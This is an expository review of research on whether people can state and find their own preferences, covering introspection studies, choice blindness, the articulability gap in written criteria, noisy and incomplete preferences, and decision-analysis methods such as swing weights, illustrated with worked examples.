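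In the most thorough test, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature. In the two studies with homes, the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best fitted a person's choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86. In a study with real films, where participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen, the correlation was 0.57.

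About half of the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. People were worse at reporting how they had combined the features, for example whether they had weighed all of them or used a shortcut.

Morris and colleagues also paid other people to estimate someone's weights after seeing all of her choices. These observers were less accurate than she was, so she was probably not just inferring her priorities from her own behaviour. This is strong evidence against the broadest version of Nisbett and Wilson's claim. Newell and Shanks go further and conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision making they reviewed, though Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that this understates the evidence.

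However, Morris and colleagues made the task easier by describing every option in words and listing the features that could matter. Someone who tastes a jam or looks at a painting has to find the words herself.

### When giving reasons changes the choice

If people struggle to explain a preference, asking them for reasons could change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about an unrelated decision. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between the students' ranking of five jams and that of trained tasters was 0.55 among students who did not analyse their reasons and only 0.11 among those who did.

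Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people focus on whatever is easiest to put into words. Someone might love a Monet without knowing why. If she has to explain herself, she may notice that the subject is only a haystack and that she doesn't care for some of the colours, and decide that she likes the painting less than she thought. In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion, which here meant ratings from students who had taken the courses. So did those who evaluated every feature of every course.

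The MIT Press Reader article points out that most of the students in the jam study tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the jams in memory. In an early version of the study, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to settle whether memory was the problem.

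Experts are the wrong standard for preference elicitation, because a student who prefers a jam that professionals dislike has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and instead measured whether people were happy with what they chose.

The researchers asked 43 women at the University of Virginia to rate five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the women first wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then picked a poster to take home, without anyone seeing her choice. About three and a half weeks later, on average, a researcher phoned to ask whether she still had the poster, had hung it up and planned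 to keep it, how much she liked it, and how much money she would want for it. The researchers reached 40 of the women.

| | Wrote reasons | Did not write reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Took the Monet or Van Gogh | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Average rating of the chosen poster beforehand, out of 9 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Later satisfaction (0 is the average for all the women) | −0.26 | 0.26 |

The women who wrote reasons liked their chosen poster at the time, but weeks later they were less satisfied with it than the women who had not written reasons. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for such a small change in procedure. With so few women, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4.

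Wilson and colleagues think that the good features of the humorous posters were easier to describe. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking these posters as for disliking them, but their reasons for the paintings were more evenly mixed. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons also matched her ratings almost perfectly. Once the poster was on her wall, she stopped analysing it, her usual taste returned, and she regretted her choice.

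One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Women who wrote reasons but still took a Monet or Van Gogh should have had nothing to regret, yet their average satisfaction was −0.10, compared with 0.23 for women who took the same posters without writing reasons. Most of the difference between the groups therefore remains when we leave out the humorous posters. These smaller groups depended on which poster each woman chose, so the comparison cannot rule the explanation out, but writing reasons may also have reduced satisfaction in some other way.

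Neither the jam study nor the poster study seems to have had a large direct replication, so their effect sizes are uncertain. A bolder idea became popular later, that people make better complex decisions if a puzzle distracts them from thinking. In an early experiment, 60 percent of people chose the best of four cars after a distraction, compared with 25 percent after careful thought. But in a large direct replication with almost 400 people, about 60 percent chose the best option whether they had thought about it or not.

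Wilson and colleagues did not conclude that people should avoid reflection. They note that concentrating on a feeling without trying to explain it does not have the same disruptive effect, and that people can probably explain quite well why they like a can opener. The women who had studied little art seemed the most affected, although this difference could have been chance. A sensible precaution is to let people choose before asking them why.

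### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations of their choices. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In some trials, they secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that in most of these trials, people did not notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring a face they had not chosen. Researchers call this choice blindness.

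People's explanations of swapped choices were about as certain, specific, emotional and complex as their explanations of real ones. If someone says she chose a face for its smile, but only the swapped-in face is smiling, the smile cannot have been her reason. Her explanations of real choices sound similar, so she may have invented some of those too. But the similarity is weak evidence of invention, because she could use the same words whether she was remembering accurately or making up a plausible reason.

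*Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) extended the method to the taste of jam and the smell of tea. The same group has also secretly altered people's answers to political questions and found that many people then defended views they had not expressed.

How often people notice depends on the task and on what counts as noticing. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people each had three of their ratings changed on a scale from "not sympathetic" to "sympathetic", and they detected 40.5 percent of the changes. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* gives a detection rate among adolescents of about 10 percent counting only those who spoke up at the time, and about 56 percent including those who said afterwards that they had noticed. Some adolescents may have been too polite to object, while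 others may have claimed to have noticed to avoid looking foolish.

People can also correct an altered answer without suspecting that someone else changed it. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants discussed their answers to a questionnaire after the researchers had moved some of their marks along the scale. Participants corrected 61 percent of the altered answers, but most of them assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Of all participants, 72 percent missed at least one change.

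*Restoring sight in choice blindness* checks participants' pupils as well as their behaviour for signs of detection they don't report, and argues that many do notice when their choice has been swapped. Others may have only a vague memory of which option they chose, especially if the two were similar. Someone who hardly cares which of two faces she picked has little reason to remember it, so her failure to notice a swap is weak evidence of how she would treat a choice that mattered to her.

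But the swap also affects what people choose later, which would be harder to explain if they were only playing along. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, say that in earlier studies people liked the swapped-in option more within seconds. This fits other evidence that choosing a thing can make people like it more, though some participants may have wanted to look consistent.

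Choice blindness is therefore a reason not to rely on people's explanations of their choices, though it does not prove that they lack preferences. Participants who did not report the swap gave fluent explanations of choices they had not made, whether they missed the swap and invented reasons without realising it or noticed it and invented them on purpose.

### Measuring what written criteria miss

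All these experiments test whether something a person has said is accurate. Another approach is to collect everything anyone can say about what makes a good story or proof, and see how much of people's preferences it fails to predict. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried this with 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements. The judgements came from decisions people had already made, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a project accepted a programmer's change, and how many votes a story received. The dataset, CreativePreferences, covers 42 prediction tasks in mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

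For each task, they compared three ways of predicting the human decision:

- programs that check features of the text automatically;
- those programs together with criteria written in words, which a language model uses to score each text;
- a language model trained directly on the texts and the decisions, which can learn patterns that nobody has described.

The table gives examples of the checks and criteria that predicted best.

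| Decision | Check by a program | Criterion in words |
|---|---|---|
| A project accepts a code change | No test that used to pass now fails | The message explains what changed and why |
| Readers vote for a story | The paragraphs and verbs suggest rising action | Small tensions keep the reader turning pages |
| The person who asked a maths question accepts an answer | The formulas are correct | Every step follows, with no jumps |

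Spangher and colleagues call the difference between the second and third predictors the articulability gap. They measure accuracy as the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For votes on stories in an online writing forum, the programs and written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model scored 0.792. The programs and criteria therefore achieved 57 percent of the trained model's improvement over guessing (0.165 of 0.292), leaving a gap of 43 percent.

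This subtraction can overstate what people are unable to say, because the researchers may have missed some good criteria. To find criteria, they had language models study successful and unsuccessful texts and propose what distinguished them, over several rounds. They then estimated how much the missing criteria were worth with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find. If nearly every animal in the latest traps belongs to a known species, there are probably few left to discover. Let μ be the share of proposals in the last round that were new, and G the improvement in accuracy from that round. The estimate for everything still undiscovered is

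G × μ / (1 − μ).

This is the total that all future rounds would add if each contributed μ times as much as the one before. If the last round improved the score by 0.004 and a quarter of its proposals were new (μ = 0.25), the missing criteria would add about 0.0013. For the stories, the estimated ceiling was 0.668, barely above the 0.665 already reached.

The estimate assumes that the most valuable criteria tend to turn up early. Spangher and colleagues tested the estimate by stopping their searches at 30 earlier points, and the later improvement stayed within it every time. This supports the estimate for further searches of the same kind, but it is weaker evidence about ideas that an experienced editor might propose and a language model never would. No experts in the fields wrote criteria specially for the study, although some criteria came from guides and rules that people had written.

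The gap can also be overstated because the trained model exploits patterns unrelated to quality. If horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more votes, the model may learn to favour the first person even though readers don't care about it. As the researchers removed such patterns from the story task, the trained model's score fell towards 0.73. Against the ceiling of 0.668, that score gives a gap of about 27 percent, lower than the 34 to 43 percent that Spangher and colleagues report for this task.

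### Which preferences are hardest to put into words

Written criteria captured at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in each of coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Individual tasks varied more than whole fields. The criteria missed 8 to 26 percent of the predictable preference in mathematics, depending on the task, and 8 to 28 percent in coding.

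Programs were poor at predicting which jokes people would like, but written criteria such as misdirection did surprisingly well, capturing about 85 percent of what the trained model could predict about the votes. In mathematics, checks for correctness hardly predicted which answers people accepted, and criteria about clear and complete reasoning were better predictors.

When the trained model and the written criteria favoured different texts, people had usually chosen the text the model favoured. When the two disagreed about academic papers, for example, the model favoured the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria did. This is evidence that the model had learned something about human decisions that the criteria missed, but citations also measure attention, so the model may have learned what is fashionable.

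Two people looked at texts that the trained model rated highly but that did not score well on the criteria, and tried to say what the texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea, which are easy to name but hard to define well enough for someone else to score. Novelty also depends on what else has been written. The trained model had learned from thousands of other texts in the field, while the language model applying the criteria was given one text at a time. Some of the gap between their ratings may therefore come from this missing information rather than from qualities people cannot put into words.

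The gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Written criteria did best at predicting what experts selected for prizes and lists, and worst at predicting votes and citations. In fiction, they predicted experts' best-of lists as well as the trained model did, but captured only 57 percent of what the model could predict about readers' votes. The difference was smaller in academia, where they captured 64 percent for prizes, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations.

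Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up by taking part in a group whose norms change too often for anyone to write down. A simpler explanation might be that experts, unlike voters, have to justify their decisions and so keep to criteria they can state. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, because panels and crowds differ in much more than size.

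Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap equals tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, but the gap is the difference between two predictors, so a better scorer or a different trained model could change it. The gap also does not show what any one person is unable to say. A forum's votes could follow a pattern that nobody can describe, even if every voter could explain her own vote.

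The method also treats personal taste as noise. If Ana loves slow, quiet stories that most of the forum ignores, her votes make the crowd harder to predict but don't add to the gap, whether or not she can explain them. To separate her taste from everyone else's, researchers would need to know who cast each vote, and Spangher and colleagues had that data only for peer review.

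## Is there a definite preference behind inconsistent answers?

Someone who cannot explain her choices may still have a definite preference behind them. This is harder to believe if she gives different answers to the same question. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, asked 175 students in China to choose between the same two bets nine times, with other questions in between. Half of them did not choose the same bet every time.

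There are three main explanations. The students may have had stable preferences that they had not yet discovered. They may have had a definite value for each bet but judged it imprecisely, so their judgments varied a little each time. Or their preferences may have been incomplete, meaning that they neither preferred one bet to the other nor were indifferent between them.

| | Discovery | Noise | Incompleteness |
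|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, repeated | Answers settle down with practice and feedback | Answers keep varying around one value | Answers vary within a range |
| Higher stakes | People take more care and settle down sooner | Errors shrink if extra effort helps | The range stays about as wide |
| A chance to decline | Few people use it once they have had practice | People use it only when the options seem almost equal | People use it throughout the range |

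### Can practice uncover a preference?

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people facing an unfamiliar task act on impulse at first, and that incentives, practice and feedback bring their choices closer to preferences they had all along. If he is right, one-off experiments mostly show how beginners behave, and people with the same tastes should end up giving the same answers wherever they started.

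The evidence that a definite preference lies behind inconsistent answers is mixed. Preference reversals became less lopsided when people traded bets in repeated auctions, but their prices may have just followed the market price. When people priced an unpleasant noise nine times, the number they had first considered kept influencing their prices throughout. Repetition alone also seems to do little to reduce reversals. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, 42.9 percent of students made the standard reversal if we compare their prices with their first choice between the bets, and 40.0 percent if we use their ninth choice.

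Plott could reply that these students had no feedback, since they played only one of their decisions, at the end. But his hypothesis is hard to test if any remaining inconsistency can be explained by a lack of practice. The hypothesis is most convincing when people can learn something about the option from experience, such as how a food tastes. They have less to learn about a bet with known odds, and most people choose a career or a cancer treatment too rarely to practise.

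### A definite value, read imprecisely

In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize, which they varied. One person never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16. In between, he accepted more often as the prize rose. He behaved as if the gamble had a definite value to him that he could judge only roughly.

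If his errors cancelled out, a researcher could ask him many times and take the average. But there is a good reason to expect biased errors. Say Ana has to price a bet that is worth $2.50 to her. She has only a noisy reading of this value, which is right on average but often wrong by several dollars. She also knows that the bets in this experiment are usually worth about $12. A reading of $2 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and she should adjust it upwards. By Bayes' rule, her best estimate is

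w × reading + (1 − w) × $12, where w = s² / (s² + n²).

The bets' values and her reading errors both follow bell curves, with standard deviations s and n respectively. The table shows her average price when s is $6.

| True value | Fairly precise reading (n = $3, w = 0.8) | Rough reading (n = $6, w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $4.40 | $7.25 |
| $12.00 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| $22.50 | $20.40 | $17.25 |

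Ana pays too much for poor bets and too little for good ones, even though each price is the best estimate she can make. With rough readings, her price for the poor bet would average about $7.25 over a hundred tries, not $2.50. If the poor bet is a 10 percent chance of $25 and the good one a 90 percent chance, she will seem to exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones. Economists call this pattern probability weighting, and it is central to prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

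*Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews models of this kind and argues that they explain many of the best-known anomalies in behavioural economics. In these models, the brain represents information imprecisely because its resources are limited, and the resulting biases may be the best response to that imprecision. The models can also explain why irrelevant features of the setting affect people's answers. For example, if the other bets were usually worth $20, Ana's average price for the $2.50 bet would rise to $11.25.

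### How sure people are of their own choices

People often know that they are unsure. In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) define cognitive uncertainty as a person's uncertainty about which decision is best for her, given her own preferences. They admit that they themselves could not say exactly what sum they would value as much as a 75 percent chance of $80. To measure cognitive uncertainty, researchers ask people after each choice how certain they are, in percent, that it was their best decision.

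In the worked example, Ana's prices respond less to a bet's true value when her readings are rougher. Enke and Graeber say several studies have likewise found that less certain people respond less to changes in the options. But in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) found that people choosing between lotteries responded more to such changes when they were less confident.

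The two groups also disagree about what people mean when they say they are uncertain. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were not fully confident in a choice. For half of the risky choices, the most important reason was that they couldn't know what they would receive. For only 22 percent of the risky choices, people gave the top rating to a reason that implied a poor decision, such as a doubtful mental shortcut. Bernheim and colleagues therefore doubt that low confidence is a good sign of a mistake.

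Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and an added question, and got almost the same result. In answer to the new question, 74 percent of those who mainly blamed the unknown payoff said it made them unsure which choice was best, while the rest said they were only reporting uncertainty about the payoff. Some people may have picked the answer that made them sound more thoughtful, but other data support Enke and Graeber. In 948 choices between a lottery and a sure sum, each of which people made five times, more people changed their answers when the lottery's payoffs were more spread out.

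Even if people understand the question perfectly, their answers do not show whether they have a definite preference. A person who is not sure how she ranks the options and a person whose ranking does not cover them can both truthfully say that they are unsure.

### Why some comparisons are harder

The basic noise model does not say which decisions will be noisy. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that a comparison is easy when the difference in value between two options is large relative to how dissimilar they are. They measure this with the ratio

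difference in total value / sum of the differences on each feature.

Suppose Ana uses 10 gigabytes of data a month and has a phone plan that costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. One rival plan costs $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte. Its monthly fee is 5 cents higher, but her data would cost $10 less, so she would save $9.95. The ratio of her saving to the sum of the two differences is 9.95/10.05, or 0.99. Another plan costs $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte. Its fee is $21.05 higher, but her data would cost $28.50 less, so she would save $7.45 and the ratio is 7.45/49.55, or 0.15. The savings are similar, but Ana is much more likely to get the second comparison wrong. In Shubatt and Yang's experiment on options with several features, people made errors more than four times as often when the ratio was lowest as when it was highest.

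This can explain why people overprice long shots. A small chance of a large prize is hard to compare with a sure sum, so people price it too close to the middle of the sums on offer. The theory predicts that changing the unit will change the bias. When Shubatt and Yang asked people to value bets as a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of as a sum of money, the valuations people gave no longer contradicted their choices.

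A later experiment provides stronger evidence against the idea of harmless random error. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) had 252 people use four methods to value pairs of lotteries. The two lotteries in each pair had the same average payoff. One pair consisted of a 2 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $3, and another of an 18 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $27. The table shows which lottery in each pair most people valued more highly.

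| People named | 2% of $30 or 20% of $3 | 18% of $30 or 20% of $27 |
|---|---|---|
| A prize with a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| A prize with a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| A chance of winning $30 | Safer | Riskier |
| A chance of winning $40 | Safer | Safer |

If people had stable preferences and their errors cancelled out, all four methods would give the same ranking. Shubatt and Yang conclude that the errors are biased, and recommend comparing only valuations that are equally difficult to make. But they assume that each person has one ranking. The same results could arise if people built a different ranking for each method.

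### Getting sure money wrong

To find out whether people misjudge lotteries or have unusual tastes for risk, a researcher needs a similar task with a right answer. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) described lotteries as sets of 100 boxes. In one lottery, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty, and the participant received the contents of a random box. Its riskless "mirror" had the same boxes but paid their average, which is always $22.50. Because the mirror involves no risk, anyone who values it at $18 is making a mistake, whatever her taste for risk.

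Participants in the main experiment made the same kinds of errors with lotteries and mirrors. They overvalued gains when few boxes held money, undervalued them when most did, and showed the reverse pattern for losses. These deviations were about 97 percent as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. People also seemed to give losses extra weight in mirrors, about 80 percent as strongly as in lotteries, even where the mirror could not lose them money. Those who misvalued mirrors more also priced lotteries further from their average winnings, with a correlation of 0.68. Oprea concluded that mistakes caused by complexity, rather than true preferences about risk, explain much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes.

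Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, blamed the pattern on a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21 percent of participants valued a clearly worse option more highly than a better one, such as 10 percent of $25 over 90 percent of $25, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments. He also showed how careless answers can produce the same pattern. Someone who picks a number between $0 and $25 at random will name $12.50 on average, which is too much for a $2.50 mirror and too little for a $22.50 one.

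*Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) answered that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. Even among participants with no errors, the average valuation of mirrors deviated significantly in the predicted direction, and people who misvalued mirrors still tended to deviate in the same way on lotteries. The average is consistent with the critics' result for the median if most careful participants valued the mirrors correctly and a minority made large errors, mostly in one direction. But carelessness could also produce the correlation between mirror and lottery valuations, because a person who answers carelessly about mirrors probably does so about lotteries too.

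Later experiments have not settled the matter. Ferdinand Vieider found that people made nearly identical choices about mirrors and lotteries, while George Wu found large differences. Bernheim and colleagues designed their own riskless tasks, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same sum, which people had to calculate. They studied two other patterns in risky choice, including people's reluctance to take small gambles. Both patterns weakened sharply in the riskless tasks when people understood that there was no risk, but remained strong in the risky ones.

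Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepted that riskless tasks can produce these patterns but denied that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had based the theory partly on general principles of perception and said it must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Part of the disagreement is over the word "preference", which Oprea uses for the ranking that matters for a person's welfare and economists often use for whatever ranking that person's choices imply.

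The mirrors show that difficulty alone can make some people's valuations look like a taste for or against risk. They don't show that difficulty explains most of how careful people value lotteries. They also can't show whether people have definite preferences about harder matters, because arithmetic determines the value of a mirror and nothing similar determines the value of a career or a marsh.

### Gaps in a ranking

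In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He showed that without it, we can often still give each option a number so that a preferred option always has the higher number. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, because the person may be unable to compare the two options.

Philosophers use a small improvement to tell a gap in someone's preferences from indifference. Suppose Ana cannot choose between a job as a nurse in her home town and one on a research ship. If she is indifferent, an extra $500 a year should make her take the nursing job, since she prefers that job with the extra money to the same job without it. If she still can't decide, she was not indifferent. The improvement must be large enough to notice, because an indifferent person could remain undecided after a change too small to detect, such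 as one more grain of sugar in a cup of coffee.

Noise can produce the same result, however. Ana may slightly prefer the ship without being sure of it, in which case $500 might not change her mind. The test therefore rules out indifference, but not a definite preference that she is unsure of.

One way to represent a gap in Ana's preferences is to give her several utility functions and say that she prefers one option to another only if all of them rank it higher. If a bet is worth between ¥15 and ¥21, depending on the function, she prefers ¥22 to the bet and the bet to ¥14, but has no preference between the bet and ¥18. The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok suggested in 2006 that such gaps could explain preference reversals. Someone who cannot compare two bets may choose one and put a higher price on the other without contradicting any preference she has.

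### Letting people decline to choose

Most experiments force people to choose, which hides any gaps in their preferences. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people pay a small sum to postpone a choice, and people did so often enough for the researchers to conclude that preferences are significantly incomplete. But a person with a definite preference might also pay to wait if she expected to be surer of it later. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer asked people to mark the range of sums for which they were unsure whether they preferred the money or a lottery, but the participants had no financial reason to report this range accurately.

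Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people leave gambles unranked and paid them based on preferences estimated from their rankings. About 40 percent of people left some gambles unranked, but rarely. People gave more inconsistent answers when they were made to choose, so forcing an answer may cause some of the inconsistency. The noise account, in which people have definite preferences but make errors in reporting them, could also explain this, because close comparisons would lead people both to leave gambles unranked and to make errors.

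Shi and colleagues used a design that makes the accounts easier to separate. They had students compare a bet with a series of sure sums. Each time, the students could pay ¥0.10 to choose an option themselves or let a computer choose at random for free. Someone with only a noisy reading can still estimate what the bet is worth to her. Choosing the better option rather than leaving it to chance gains her, on average, half the difference in value between the two. She should therefore pay the fee unless the sum is within ¥0.20 of her estimate, a range ¥0.40 wide.

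The students' ranges were much wider. They averaged ¥1.35 for a 70 percent chance of ¥24 and ¥4.74 for a 25 percent chance of ¥80. About 65 percent of students used the computer at least twice in one of the tasks. This is good evidence against the view that people always have a best guess and act on it. But ¥0.10 was worth less than two US cents, so some students may have had a preference and not bothered to work it out.

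People might also randomise because they like to. In 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same question three times in a row, after telling them it would be repeated. 71 percent changed their answer at some point, which is hard to explain by forgetting or inattention. One theory is that people who are unsure of their tastes vary their choices to hedge against picking badly. A simpler possibility is that they like mixtures for their own sake, but Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, found that less than 15 percent of observations fitted such a taste.

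Gaps do not explain most of the inconsistency in Shi and colleagues' data. A student whose range for one bet lies wholly above her range for the other should always choose the bet with the higher range. But of the 119 students whose ranges did not overlap, including those who never randomised, 60 switched between the bets over the nine choices. Of the 96 students with a range for at least one bet, 49 had named a price outside it.

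Shi and colleagues also simulated the experiment a million times to see how many reversals the students' gaps would produce. The simulated reversal rates were between 10 and 25 percent, but the actual rate was 47.5 percent. Standard reversals were also about nine times as common as opposite ones, compared with at most 1.7 times in the simulations. The predictions came much closer to the actual results when the researchers estimated the randomness in choices and in prices separately. The method of asking therefore had an effect in addition to that of any gaps.

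### Do repeated choices reveal a ranking?

If people's choices vary, one choice and one price are weak evidence about what they prefer. Loomes and Pogrebna's *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017) shows how such evidence can mislead, using 100 imaginary people who value a safer bet and a long shot equally but are less precise about the long shot. When choosing between a bet and a sure sum somewhat above that value, each person has a 27 percent chance of choosing the bet if it is the long shot, but only a 7 percent chance if it is the safer bet.

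A person goes in a circle in the standard direction by choosing the long shot over the sum, the sum over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the long shot. The chance of this is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13 percent. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5, or about 3 percent. Because the standard circle is more common, the choices would look systematically contradictory to a researcher, even though the people's preferences are consistent.

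Loomes and Pogrebna therefore measured each person's central tendency from repeated choices. They had 101 people choose between each bet and nine sums from £4 to £12, four times each, in mixed order. They took a bet's value to be the sum at which the person would choose the bet half the time, and compared this with eight direct choices between the bets. Only 10 people usually chose one bet while valuing the other more highly. Another 10 were tied on one of the measures, and the remaining 81 were consistent. In a second experiment, reversals were again rare when values came from repeated choices, but common when the same people priced the bets directly.

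This is the best evidence that people have a definite ranking behind their variable choices, at least for simple bets. But the result may depend partly on the sums Loomes and Pogrebna offered. Their long shot paid £12 on average, and nobody was offered a larger sure sum, which could have kept down the value people put on the bet. Shi and colleagues also worked out prices from choices, yet found many reversals. They asked about one bet at a time and searched for the long shot's price between ¥0 and ¥80, though it paid only ¥20 on average. Shubatt and Yang's theory predicts that a range like that would raise the long shot's price.

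Discovery, noise and incompleteness are all consistent with people changing their answers, feeling unsure, and doing both most often when options are close, so these observations do little to separate the accounts. The effect of higher stakes is not much more informative. Real payments have done little to reduce reversals, and Oprea found similar results with higher stakes. These findings could reflect incompleteness, noise that effort cannot reduce, or preferences that people need feedback to discover.

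Varying the starting point and the format, and letting people decline freely, is more informative. Starting points can have a lasting effect on answers, which is evidence against the view that people discover a preference they already have. Errors that cancel out cannot explain the results from the four formats. People decline over a wider range than noise alone predicts, but missing rankings cannot explain why they switch between bets whose ranges do not overlap. The most plausible view is therefore that people have a definite ranking of options that are far enough apart, but for closer options they may have no ranking, or none they can find without more effort, and the form of the question then has more influence on the answer.

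## How can an analyst help someone work out what they want?

If the form of a question shapes the answer when options are close, an analyst can at least choose the form carefully. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, proposed doing this openly. They wanted survey designers to act like architects and help people build values they can defend. They thought designers too often act like archaeologists, uncovering values that are supposed to be there already.

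Analysts usually use tools from decision analysis, which breaks a hard choice into parts that a person can judge one at a time. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the best-known version in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The person lists her objectives, chooses a measure for each, says how much she values different levels of each measure, and weighs the objectives against each other. She then checks whether the results make sense to her and revises her answers if they don't.

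### Choosing a flat in steps

Suppose Ana is choosing between three flats and cares about rent, commute and size. On each measure, she scores the worst flat 0 and the best 100.

| Flat | Monthly rent (score) | Commute (score) | Size (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal Street | $900 (100) | 50 minutes (0) | 55 m² (60) |
| Hill Road | $1,050 (50) | 20 minutes (100) | 40 m² (0) |
| Park Lane | $1,200 (0) | 35 minutes (70) | 70 m² (100) |

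The middle scores take some thought. Every dollar of rent matters equally to Ana, so $1,050 scores 50. But cutting her commute from 50 minutes to 35 would be a bigger relief than cutting it from 35 to 20, so 35 minutes scores 70. These scores describe how strongly she prefers one level to another. Morton (2017) points out in *Multiattribute value elicitation* that most people find strength of preference a natural idea, but an observer cannot see it in their choices.

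To set the weights, the analyst asks Ana to imagine a flat with the worst features of all three: $1,200 a month, a 50-minute commute and 40 square metres. Which feature would she most like to change to the best level? She picks the commute, which gets 100 points. She says that cutting the rent to $900 would be 60 percent as good, and enlarging the flat to 70 square metres 40 percent as good. These are called swing weights, because each one measures the value of a swing from the worst level to the best. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a flat's overall value is

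0.5 × commute score + 0.3 × rent score + 0.2 × size score.

Hill Road gets 65, Park Lane 55 and Canal Street 42.

Ana can now check the trade-offs her points imply. If $300 of rent is worth 60 points, each point is worth $5 a month. Cutting the commute from 50 minutes to 35 is worth 70 points, so she should be willing to pay $350 a month for it. If she finds that absurd and says she would pay $200, the full cut to 20 minutes is worth about 57 points instead of 100, and Hill Road beats Canal Street by only 87 points to 84.

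Next, the analyst varies the answers to see when the result would change, which is called sensitivity analysis. Hill Road stays ahead as long as Ana would pay more than $270 a month to cut her commute from 50 minutes to 20. She can probably judge this more easily than whether commuting deserves a weight of 0.5.

Adding up scores makes sense only if the value of one feature doesn't depend on the others. Morton imagines a buyer who would use the extra space in a cheap house for parties. If the house were expensive, he couldn't afford parties, and the space would only give him more to clean. No single score for space would describe what he wants, so the analyst has to look for such cases before adding up scores.

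### Why a weight needs a range

Now suppose the rents are $1,020, $1,050 and $1,080, and nothing else has changed. The cheapest flat still scores 100 on rent and the most expensive 0, but the difference is only $60, a fifth of what it was. The swing is therefore worth 12 points instead of 60, and Park Lane beats Hill Road by 110 points to 106. If Ana had just told the analyst that rent was 30 percent of her decision, Hill Road would still have won by 65 to 55, because a saving of $60 would have counted as much as a saving of $300.

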